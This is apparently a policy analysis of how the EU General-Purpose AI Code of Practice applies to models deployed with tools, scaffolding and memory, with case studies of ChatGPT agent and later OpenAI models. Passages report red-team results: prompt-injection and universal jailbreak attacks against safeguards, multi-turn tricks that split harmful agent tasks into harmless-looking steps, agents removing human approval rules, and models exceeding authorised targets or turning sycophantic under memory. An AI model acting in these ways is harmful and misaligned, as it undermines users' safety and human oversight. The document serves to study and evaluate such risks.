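The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Readers of a summary may therefore be unable to tell whether the company tested its model with the chatbot's actual tools or a simpler substitute.

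### Monitoring and updates after launch

After launch, signatories must monitor the model for signs that its risks are no longer acceptable. Measure 3.5 contains the only explicit rule for integrated products. If a signatory provides or deploys AI systems that use its own model, its monitoring must include "monitoring the model as part of these AI systems". The chatbot company therefore has to monitor how the model behaves inside the chatbot. It can do this, for example, through user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs.

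The API company must also monitor its model, but it has no express duty to monitor it inside its customers' products. It can talk to customers, follow public forums and analyse the requests that reach its own servers, but it often won't learn what happens after the model responds. For example, it may see that the model wrote a command without knowing whether the customer's software ran it.

The AI Office has encouraged companies to use this kind of information. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office explained to signatories on 17 July 2026 how analysing real-world use can support monitoring and risk assessment. It presented such analysis as a complement to tests before launch.

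Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. This access must include the version on the market that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Because a model with different tools counts as a different version, the most capable one may well be the chatbot's version with a browser. The chatbot company would then have to arrange suitable access for outside evaluators, even though it doesn't sell access to anyone. The requirement doesn't apply to models that are no riskier than a model whose safety the company has already established.

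New features can require a new assessment even if the company has not trained the model further. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The measure's examples include material changes in the model's affordances, such as "access to additional tools", and in its "integrations into AI systems". Giving a chatbot a tool that lets it make bank transfers might therefore require an update, though adding a new button would not.

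It is less clear when the company must finish the update. If the update results from a deliberate change to a model, the company must complete both the update and a full risk assessment before it makes the change available. In other cases, it has a reasonable time after it becomes aware of the problem. The glossary treats a model with different tools as a different version of the model, so the chatbot company should finish the assessment before it launches a new tool, though it could argue that the tool changes only the chatbot. The same should apply to launches like ChatGPT agent, which let OpenAI's chatbot operate a web browser.

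The answer is harder if the company puts the same version of the model, with the same tools, into a new product for a much larger audience. That is a change in integration, but it may not be a change to the model. On a literal reading, the company could launch first and update the report afterwards. Doing the assessment first would better serve the chapter's purpose, especially as the company chooses its own launch date. The API company usually learns of a customer's new product only when it appears, so the reasonable time after discovery is the natural rule in its case.

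A company can reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, it must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it sets in advance. The chapter lists user access, computing power at inference time and affordances as possible triggers. The chatbot company might therefore decide to run automated tests whenever it connects a new tool, and to start a full assessment if the results are worse than expected.

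For its most capable models, a signatory must in any case provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. A company that keeps adding tools to its chatbot can't easily claim this.

### The three readings against the text

These provisions do not directly specify whether the company must assess the model or the chatbot. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, offers a method for interpreting the chapter, although it deals with a different part, Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk.

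The study considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding provisions and related law, and then the purpose. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality (a burden should not exceed what its aim requires) and effet utile (an interpreter should prefer a reading that gives a rule practical effect). The study's recommendations concern management, not product testing, so they do not settle the dispute over chatbots. But the drafters of Commitment 8 may have had products in mind, since its suggested owners of systemic risk include a company's head of product, and the managers below may each be responsible for "specific products".

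Some of the wording supports the model-only reading. Recital (b) excludes AI systems, and the central decision in the chapter is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Measure 4.1 also requires companies to define risk tiers, which are levels of risk that call for particular safeguards, "in terms of model capabilities". Supporters of this reading can also cite the European Commission's text of *Recital 114* of the Act, under which providers must identify and mitigate systemic risks whether they offer the model on its own or "embedded in an AI system or a product". If the duties are the same in both cases, embedding the model arguably doesn't change what the company must assess.

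The tiers are weak support. The chapter counts tool use and autonomous operation among a model's capabilities, and evaluators must measure capabilities with tools that match expected use, so a model may reach a tier with a browser that it would not reach without one. The tiers may also take other measures into account, and the company must base its final decision on everything it learned in the assessment, including about oversight and user numbers. Under Recital 114, a company can't escape its duties by putting the model into a product, but that doesn't mean it can ignore the product when it tests the model.

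Measure 3.5 is even harder to reconcile with the model-only reading. If only the model in isolation mattered, the rule on monitoring it inside the company's own systems would have no function, and neither would the rule on updates after a change in integration. Effet utile, the principle that provisions should be read so that they have an effect, therefore rules out the model-only reading, at least for companies that rely on the Code.

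The best argument for the whole-product reading is the Code's purpose. Under recital (i), signatories agree to interpret all commitments and measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The recital calls this approach "particularly important" because AI is developing quickly. If nearly everyone uses the model through the chatbot, an assessment that leaves out part of the chatbot may miss the risk. The rules on user numbers, filters and monitoring fit this argument, and recital 114 at least mentions products.

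But the purpose is to deal with systemic risks, which the Act ties to models' high-impact capabilities. Suppose thieves copy the stored memories of ten million users because the chatbot company left a database unprotected. This breach of privacy would be just as serious if the chatbot ran on a very weak model, so the risk has nothing to do with high-impact capabilities. The whole-product reading would still bring it into the systemic-risk assessment. Other laws, above all on data protection, deal with such failures.

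Under the whole-product reading, recital (b)'s exclusion of AI systems would also have little effect. The European Commission states in its questions and answers that the Code does not create new obligations or extend existing ones. Someone who favours the reading could reply that Article 55 of the Act already covers the whole product, because it refers to risks from a model's "use". That is a possible argument about the Act, but the Code does not support it.

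The in-context reading fits the text best because it gives effect to both halves of recital (b). The company assesses the model, but considers how it will behave with foreseeable software and computing resources. The provisions on the surrounding system take the same approach. Evaluators elicit the model's capabilities under conditions of expected use, and the company monitors the model as part of its systems. When the company adds a tool, it reassesses whether the model's risks are acceptable.

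The readings lead to different results in practice:

| Situation | Model-only | In-context | Whole-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company connects a browser to its chatbot | No new test | Test the model with this browser or an equivalent one, if the change is material | Test the finished chatbot |
| Criminals could run a stolen copy of the model with better tools | Test the model without those tools | Test the model with tools as good as the criminals' | Not covered by a test of the chatbot as sold |
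| Thieves copy users' stored memories from an unprotected database | Not covered | Not covered, unless the model's capabilities contributed | Covered, if the harm is large enough |

In the second situation, the Code requires more than assessing the finished product, so a company that tests its chatbot exactly as customers use it may still fail to meet Appendix 3.2.

The main weakness of the in-context reading is that it relies on vague terms. A company must match expected use with "equivalent" tools, anticipate what is "reasonably foreseeable" and react to "material" changes. It could test its model with simple research software and three invented notes, and declare this equivalent to a chatbot with a year of memories. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies a similar problem for biological risks. Providers have considerable discretion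 over how they evaluate these risks, and they have mostly evaluated standard deployment outside the company. They have paid less consistent attention to other contexts that could change the risk, such as programmes that give trusted users special access.

The AI Office could reduce this vagueness without changing the Code, because recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance. For example, the guidance could state when a test set-up is close enough to a product with long-term memory. The European Commission also plans to review the Code at least every two years. A revised version would not bind existing signatories automatically, since the Commission would invite them to sign it.

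### Who has agreed to follow the chapter

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and has a separate note on xAI. It is unclear why the total is now lower, but signatories may withdraw at any time.

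xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported in advance. It must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. For the assessment of systemic risk, it has made the same commitments as OpenAI or Google. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

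The length of the list is a poor guide to how many companies must assess systemic risk, because a company with less advanced models can also sign the chapter. Such a company specifies which of those models it will cover.

Signing also does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit that way. Only harmonised standards and common specifications carry that presumption. The chapter states in its objectives that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. If the chatbot company carries out every measure but tests a poor substitute for its chatbot, the AI Office can still ask whether the company has met Article 55.

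The Code is not binding, but it still affects a company like Meta, which has not signed it and builds its models into its own assistant. Like any non-signatory, Meta must show that it complies with the EU's rules by other means, such as comparing its measures with the Code's. The European Commission says non-signatories may get more requests for access to their models, so that the AI Office can run its own evaluations, and may have to give more detail about changes to a model over its lifetime. According to GovAI, the Commission also draws on the Code when it judges alternative approaches.

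If Meta tested a model without the tools available in its assistant, a comparison with the Code would reveal the gap. Meta would not have broken a commitment, because it never accepted Appendix 3.2, but it would have to explain how its tests still met the Act's requirement of state-of-the-art evaluation. It might succeed if it had measured the effect of the tools in some other way. Arguing that tools are irrelevant because Article 55 refers only to models would be much riskier, given how much of the Code concerns tools.

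The AI Office has begun to ask for such explanations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, concludes that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

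## ChatGPT agent: tools and memory added to a provider's product

On 17 July 2025, a week after the Code came out, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a mode of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a virtual computer. A user could ask it to turn an analysis of three competitors into a slide deck, or to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. OpenAI provided both the model and the product, and it later signed the Code. The model duties did not yet apply at launch, but the case is useful for working out what they would require when a company gives its own chatbot new tools.

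### What the agent added

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an agent with a visual browser for clicking and typing on websites, a text browser for reading pages more quickly, and a terminal for running code. The agent could also read data from services such as Gmail and GitHub through connectors. OpenAI had already offered some of these abilities separately in its Operator product, which could use websites, and its deep research feature, which could write long reports from online sources.

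The launch also included a newly trained model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for the launch, describes "a new agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3", a reasoning model that ChatGPT already offered. OpenAI trained the new model to ask for confirmation before a purchase, to ignore malicious instructions on websites, and to refuse certain tasks, such as bank transfers. The company did not disclose whether the model came from the same pre-training run as o3.

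The product remained in use longer than this model. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, lists models from the later GPT-5 series. OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent and now directs users to its successor, ChatGPT Work.

EU users did not get the agent at launch. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Finally Rolling Out ChatGPT Agent for Eligible Users After Week-Long Delay* (2025) reported that the rollout was complete on 24 July but still excluded Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* later listed the agent as available in all supported countries, including for companies that keep their data in the EU. The exact date of the EU launch is unclear. OpenAI's release notes, also titled *ChatGPT agent* (2025), record the agent's arrival in business and education plans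 on 8 August 2025, but not its launch in the EU.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI and its partners ran some tests on the model with only part of its toolset and others on a pre-release version of the whole product.

| Test | Set-up | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions on websites | Model with its visual browser, without the product's other defences | Ignored irrelevant instructions in 95 per cent of cases, but resisted only 67 per cent of attacks that told it to fetch private data and pass it on |
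| Hacking exercises | Model with hacking tools but no web browsing | About as good as o3 |
| Ten biology questions that need a thorough literature search | Version without refusals, used through ChatGPT | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| Attempts by 16 biosafety specialists to get past the safeguards | Pre-release product | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds |
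| Quizzes for non-biologists on making two biological agents | Pre-release product, compared with ordinary web search | Abrin: 50.5 per cent with the agent, 44.7 without; anthrax: 36.9 with, 37.8 without |

OpenAI designed the quiz study to detect only a large effect, so the results can't rule out a modest one. For each of the 16 submissions in the test with the specialists, OpenAI either fixed the underlying problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable.

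The agent was less safe than a predecessor on at least one measure. It refused 89 per cent of requests for high-stakes financial actions, such as account transfers, while the version of Operator that ran on o3 had refused 98 per cent.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, and described the decision as a precaution. Its earlier models had come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across it.

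The agent's tools were part of the concern. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent, found that it performed roughly as well as o3 on tasks where searching and combining sources helped little, and better where this helped a lot. SecureBio thought this gave the agent some new capabilities that would be useful to a malicious actor. Testing the agent without its browser would probably not have revealed them.

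During two of SecureBio's tests, the agent apparently changed. It stopped running long chains of searches and code and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. The cause is unknown, so this doesn't prove that the software around the model was responsible. But an outside tester who works through a company's product can't hold the set-up constant, so the results can depend on changes to the product.

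OpenAI had a reason to leave the browser out of the hacking exercises. The exercises are public, and a model that finds the solution online gets a high score without showing that it can hack. Leaving out the browser makes sense for measuring the model's own skill, but the results are less informative about what a criminal could do with the agent, because the criminal could use the browser to look things up.

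Once OpenAI had adopted the High classification, it had to show that its safeguards were good enough. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI's argument for a product's safety depended on safeguards and not just on the model's limited abilities. The model had been trained to refuse, and it responded safely to 87.9 per cent of the specialists' most difficult prompts. For the rest, OpenAI relied on two other models, a fast classifier that picked out anything related to biology and a slower monitor that decided whether to block it. The monitor caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous content in a separate set of hard examples.

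The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. A universal attack is a single method that defeats the safeguards across many questions. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities behind all seven. Testing the model alone could not have shown whether these attacks got past the classifier and the monitor.

### A new model, a new version or only a system?

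The agent was clearly an AI system. Whether it also contained a new model depends on the pre-training run, under the lifecycle rule in paragraph 23 of the Guidelines. If the agent's model came from o3's run, it and o3 are legally one model, even though OpenAI called the agent's model new. Under the Code, they would be two versions of that model. If OpenAI used a separate run, the agent had a new model, which needed its own documentation and summary of training content. The phrase "same family" suggests a shared run but does not establish it.

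The compliance deadline depends on whether the model behind ChatGPT agent is a version of o3 or came from a separate training run. Because o3 was on the market before 2 August 2025, another version of it would also have until August 2027 to comply. A model from a separate run would have had to comply at once if it first reached the EU after 2 August 2025. The agent's model probably arrived after that date, because OpenAI was still excluding the EU on 24 July.

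The case is harder when a company adds tools without any training, as if OpenAI had only connected o3 to a browser and a terminal. Paragraph 23 covers "any subsequent development of the model", but the European Commission doesn't define development. Its example techniques are distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantisation (storing the parameters less precisely) and merging the parameters of several models. All three produce new or altered parameters, which suggests that connecting a browser develops the system and not the model. Recital 97 fits this view because it says that adding components turns a model into a system.

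The narrower interpretation of "model", which excludes tools such as a browser, is more convincing, though the broader one has some support. The Commission says it understands "model" in a broad sense, and a footnote to paragraph 23 mentions "other post-training enhancements" alongside fine-tuning. Some researchers use that phrase for tools and scaffolding too. But the footnote explains what may follow a pre-training run, and it would be an odd place to extend the meaning of "model" to a browser.

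The company must still keep assessing the model's systemic risk while the model is in use, and paragraph 24 mentions more thorough measures "before key decisions in the lifecycle". Giving a widely used model control of a browser could well be such a decision, even if the company has not changed the parameters.

### Would the launch require an updated Model Report?

If a signatory with a Model Report for o3 launched the same agent today as a version of that model, it would almost certainly have to update the report first. OpenAI had trained the model further and given it more tools, and Measure 7.6 lists additional tools as a possible reason for an update. OpenAI also acknowledged in its launch post that the agent's tools and broader reach raised its "overall risk profile".

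A signatory must assess each systemic risk, and OpenAI had introduced new safeguards for one of them. OpenAI could reply that the agent was no better than o3 at hacking or AI research, but that would not address the risk covered by the new safeguards.

A month earlier, OpenAI had made a smaller change by launching o3-pro, which used the same underlying model as o3 but spent longer on each answer. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* referred readers to the existing o3 system card for safety details. Under the Code, that would be enough only if the assessment of o3 had already covered such long reasoning. Otherwise, OpenAI should at least run some lighter tests.

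Study mode, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025, shows why new training is a poor test of whether a change is material. It makes ChatGPT behave like a tutor, asking questions instead of just giving the answer. At launch it ran on system instructions, and OpenAI planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. That training would count as development of the model, though the launch probably did not, and neither step would make much difference to systemic risk.

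### The same questions for ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT's long-term memory works mainly outside the model's parameters. It consists of saved memories, which are notes about the user, and a feature that draws on past conversations. OpenAI released the second feature to paying users in the EU in May 2025 and to free users there in June, and both groups had to switch it on. In October 2025, OpenAI began automatically choosing which saved memories to keep prominent, based partly on how recent a detail was and how often the user discussed the topic.

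Memory may still involve some training. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time, partly to make it better at deciding when to save a memory. If the company did this through training, as seems likely, some of the skill of deciding what to save was in the model, even though the memories were in a database.

Adding memory does not create a new model, because it involves no new pre-training run. It may create a new version under the Code, depending on how the company builds the memory feature. The company has to consider each risk separately to decide whether the Model Report needs an update.

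Remembering facts about a user, such as that they are vegetarian, makes no difference to most risks. Memory matters most clearly for personalised manipulation and less obviously for biological misuse. In the agent's system card, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, and it considered the risk that someone could combine harmless-looking answers from several sessions. A memory that carries a project from one session to the next could make combining them easier. It would probably save a determined attacker only some note-taking, but OpenAI should check this.

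Memory can also make another tool more dangerous. OpenAI left memory on in ordinary ChatGPT but disabled it in ChatGPT agent at launch, because a malicious website might have tricked the agent into revealing what it remembered. A leak of one person's stored information is not a systemic risk, but the example shows that a company has to assess a new feature together with the existing ones.

Later products combined memory with more autonomy or more data. Pulse, a feature introduced in September 2025, used memory and past chats to research topics for the user overnight. Computer History, which reached some EU users in August 2026, lets ChatGPT refer to a record of what a user has done in selected apps and websites. It works only when memory is switched on.

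| Change | New training? | Likely to be material? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Yes | Yes |
| o3-pro's longer reasoning | Apparently not | Only if the earlier assessment did not cover it |
| Study mode | Not at launch | No |
| Memory of past conversations | Little or none | Possibly for manipulation, probably not for other risks |
| Search and sorting for saved memories | Probably not | No |
| Memory in an agent that can act on websites | Not necessarily | More likely than memory in a chatbot |

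These answers are uncertain because the Code sets no numerical threshold for "material". The test is whether a change undermines the company's own case for the model's safety. Adding a browser and a memory may not undermine that case if the Model Report already covers them, but could invalidate it if the report describes only a simple chatbot. So two companies could launch identical features and only one would have to update its report. This encourages companies to consider likely features in advance, but a company could also describe future uses so broadly that almost nothing counts as a change.

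Gradual change is another difficulty. In August 2026 alone, OpenAI let ChatGPT Work act on websites that require a login, start tasks when an email arrives, and send messages through Apple's Messages app. OpenAI's own argument about biological risk, that small steps can add up, also applies to product features, even though each addition may look minor. The Code helps by requiring an update every six months for the most capable models, but a great deal can change in that time.

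### What the Commission has said about agents

In its answer on the AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, the European Commission applies both sets of rules to agents. It also says that for a model with systemic risk, the provider's risk management covers the model's autonomous capabilities and "its agentic use". The Commission cites several parts of the Code in support, including the passage on testing a model with tools that match its expected use.

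This favours the in-context reading, but the answer does not cover memory or when a new tool requires a new assessment. The Commission also calls its considerations "only preliminary at this stage". It has invited bids from outside experts to help evaluate the safety and security of agents, and may develop further strategies if necessary.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, emphasised the general-purpose AI system more. She said on 16 April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as having elements of such systems, and that the transparency rules for generative AI also apply, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. The AI Office was still assessing the new risks at the time.

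This remark would be weak support for a company's claim that the model duties don't extend to agents. A general-purpose AI system runs on a general-purpose model by definition, so calling an agent a system doesn't remove the duties for the model underneath. If only the system rules applied, the provider of a very powerful agent might have few duties beyond transparency, which would contradict the Service Desk's answer.

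### Testing the model and its safeguards in autumn 2026

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both are available in ChatGPT Work, the coding product Codex and the API, so users get the same model in several set-ups. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical risk, but rated only Astra "High" for AI self-improvement.

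OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts for capabilities and safeguards. The outline in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) shows that the safeguards part also separates safety training from real-time protections. This roughly matches the legal distinction between model and system.

An outside test shows why the separation is useful. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared variants of Astra with the same underlying checkpoint, a saved state of the model, but different safeguards:

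- One variant had no biological safeguards at all, whether in the model or around it.
- Another ran without the external biological filters, so that any refusal had to come from the model.
- Others had the full safeguards of the released product.

SecureBio asked the variants for help evading screening, the checks meant to keep dangerous biological material from people who might misuse it. The variants with full safeguards refused every time. But an early variant without the external filters rarely refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models in the same set-up. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

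If SecureBio had tested only the variants with full safeguards, it would have seen only refusals and would not have learned that the model itself contributed very few of them. Even those variants may not have been equivalent to the whole product, which in ChatGPT Work also includes a browser and connected apps.

OpenAI has also used data from its products to test models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for the previous flagship, includes a simulation based on internal Codex traffic to forecast how the model might misbehave in use. Such data can make a test more realistic than invented tasks would, but OpenAI's staff may use Codex differently from its customers.

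Readers need to know which set-up produced these results. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-5.6 Sol was tested without production safeguards, so the 48 per cent figure doesn't show how often the product customers used would have done the same.

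A model's name may not be enough to identify the version. In August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI added the month of release in its system card to tell the two apart.

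## Experiments that test one model with and without tools, scaffolding and memory

If a model behaved the same way wherever a company used it, the company could learn what to expect from its chatbot by testing the model alone, and the choice between the three readings would matter little. Researchers have tested whether this is true by keeping the model fixed and changing what surrounds it, such as the tools, scaffolding, memory or course of the conversation.

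If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the tools, scaffolding or memory caused the difference. Its size gives an idea of how wrong a company could be if it tested one set-up and sold another. These experiments don't show that any harm is systemic, since they count solved exercises, unsafe file edits or flattering answers in a laboratory. They also don't settle what Article 55 requires, which is a question of law.

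### Tools and scaffolding

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares an unnamed leading model's hacking performance with different scaffolds, the software around the model. The institute's staff spent two weeks refining the system prompt, giving the model better tools and changing how the agent handled long tasks. With the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model scored nearly 10 percentage points higher than it had with the institute's previous best scaffold. The best scaffold reached a success rate of 25 per cent with about 13 per cent of the tokens that a non-optimised scaffold needed.

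The 10-point gain is over a scaffold that was already good, so the gap between a bare model and a well-equipped one is probably larger. The institute concluded that current tests may underestimate what models can do in cyberattacks.

Comparisons that change only the tools are harder to find in biology. ChatGPT agent beat o3 on questions that need a literature search, but OpenAI had changed the model as well as the tools, so the result doesn't isolate the browser's effect.

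In software engineering, scaffolds seem to matter less than they once did. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent designs, lists scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6 per cent with the weakest scaffold to 53.6 per cent with the strongest. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6 per cent with a far more elaborate one. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best scaffolds had their largest advantage over a simple agent in late 2024, and that the gap has since narrowed. It could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference.

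METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no clear difference between two products that developers had built for their own models and METR's general-purpose scaffolds. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a simple loop called ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in a more complex scaffold called Triframe. It compared time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

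When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples and Codex in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in case Claude Code needed more tokens, but this barely changed the result.

METR's result helps a company that wants to rely on the Code's word "equivalent", because a plain research scaffold may be a fair substitute for the finished product on software tasks. But METR compared one working scaffold with another, so its result doesn't justify testing a model without any tools. METR also ran the agents entirely on their own, whereas people who use Claude Code or Codex often check the work as it goes along.

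Outside software engineering, the choice of scaffold can still matter a lot. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested several models on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that often require searching the web or reading files. Changing only the scaffold moved the accuracy of one model, a version of Claude Opus, by as much as 28 percentage points on the harder questions. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. A company therefore can't assume that scaffolds will matter less as its models improve.

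Removing a model's tools can have little effect on its performance. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), evaluators gave two models hacking exercises and removed the tools for running Python, running commands or editing text. Scores fell only slightly because the agents generally found simple workarounds, although they used more tokens. A company that removes a risky tool from its chatbot but leaves a similar one in place should therefore check whether the model can still do the same things.

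### Behaviour over many steps

Scaffolds can also affect how safely a model behaves, though less predictably. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions tested for bias, truthfulness, appropriate refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

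When the models answered directly, 75.9 per cent of their answers were safe. Two of the scaffolds hardly changed this. The share was 75.1 per cent with a loop that let the model call simple tools, and 75.0 per cent when a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. It fell to 68.6 per cent with the third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, has the model work on each part separately and combines the results.

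Part of that drop may come from the test itself, because most of the questions were multiple-choice and splitting them usually removed the answer options from the parts. In a separate experiment, switching between multiple-choice and open questions alone changed scores on most of the tests by about 5 to 20 points. The effect of scaffolding also differed widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. A company therefore can't test its model without the scaffold and then apply a standard correction.

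Gringras scored what the models wrote, but an agent can also do harm through its actions. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 365 harmful tasks inside the same agent software, with tools such as a browser, a terminal and a database. Each task came in two versions, one in which the user asked for the harmful result in a single message and one that spread the request over an average of about three messages that each looked harmless. For example, a user might nickname a destructive command "backup" and later ask the agent to run the backup.

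The agents completed the harmful task more often when the user had split it into several requests, by an average of 16 percentage points. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek completed almost 89 per cent of the split tasks and had little room to get worse, so its smaller increase is not reassuring. Since the model, tools and harmful goal stayed the same in each comparison, this is strong evidence that single-request tests miss some of the misuse that longer conversations make possible.

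Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, studied a similar problem in a simulated office. The user first asks for ordinary file edits and later for a dangerous one, such as removing the human approval step from a company's rules for releasing software. The researchers counted a failure only if the file ended up in an unsafe state, regardless of what the model wrote about it. Their benchmark has 157 scenarios, 22 of which contain only harmless requests.

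Across nine models, 44.4 per cent of the risky cases ended in an unsafe change. The rate ranged from 20.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Dangerous requests in the first message succeeded less often than most later ones. But the early and late requests came from different scenarios, so this comparison is weaker evidence about long conversations than Li and colleagues' matched pairs.

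The researchers also moved four of the models from the benchmark's own simple scaffold, which can only list, read and write files, into other agent software. This is close to the situation of a company that tests a model in a research set-up and sells it in a product. Because a model that never edits anything would look perfectly safe, they calculated a second measure, the Safe Agency Score:

score = s × max(b − u, 0)

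Here s is the share of harmless tasks that the model completes correctly, b is the share of harmless tasks in which it changes any file, and u is the share of risky cases in which it makes the unsafe change. A model scores high only if it completes the harmless tasks and avoids the unsafe changes.

| Model | Scaffold | Unsafe changes | Safe Agency Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Benchmark's own | 23.1% | 68.5% |
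| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Benchmark's own | 20.5% | 45.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 46.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | Benchmark's own | 20.6% | 62.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | Hermes Agent | 21.8% | 69.8% |

GPT-5.3 Codex made about a sixth as many unsafe changes in OpenAI's Codex software as in the simple scaffold. But its Safe Agency Score fell almost to zero, because it rarely made harmless changes there either. A company that looked only at the number of unsafe changes would have mistaken this inactivity for good judgement. The increase for Claude Haiku 4.5 amounts to about six scenarios. Each scenario ran only once, so chance could explain it.

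The failure rate was 93.3 per cent in the scenarios that Bisconti and colleagues classify under loss of control, one of the four risks named in the Code. These scenarios consist of office tasks such as changing an approval rule in a file, and the researchers accept that the models may have missed why the edit mattered. Such mistakes could weaken human oversight of a real AI system, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether they could do so on a scale that would make the risk systemic.

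### Memory and user profiles

Memory had some of the largest effects. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception, then asked the model a related question. They asked 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on moral dilemmas with a widely accepted answer. The model received the question alone, with the full earlier conversation, or with notes on that conversation from one of three commercial memory systems.

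The researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, and measured how often it switched to the wrong answer that the user favoured. These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
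| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

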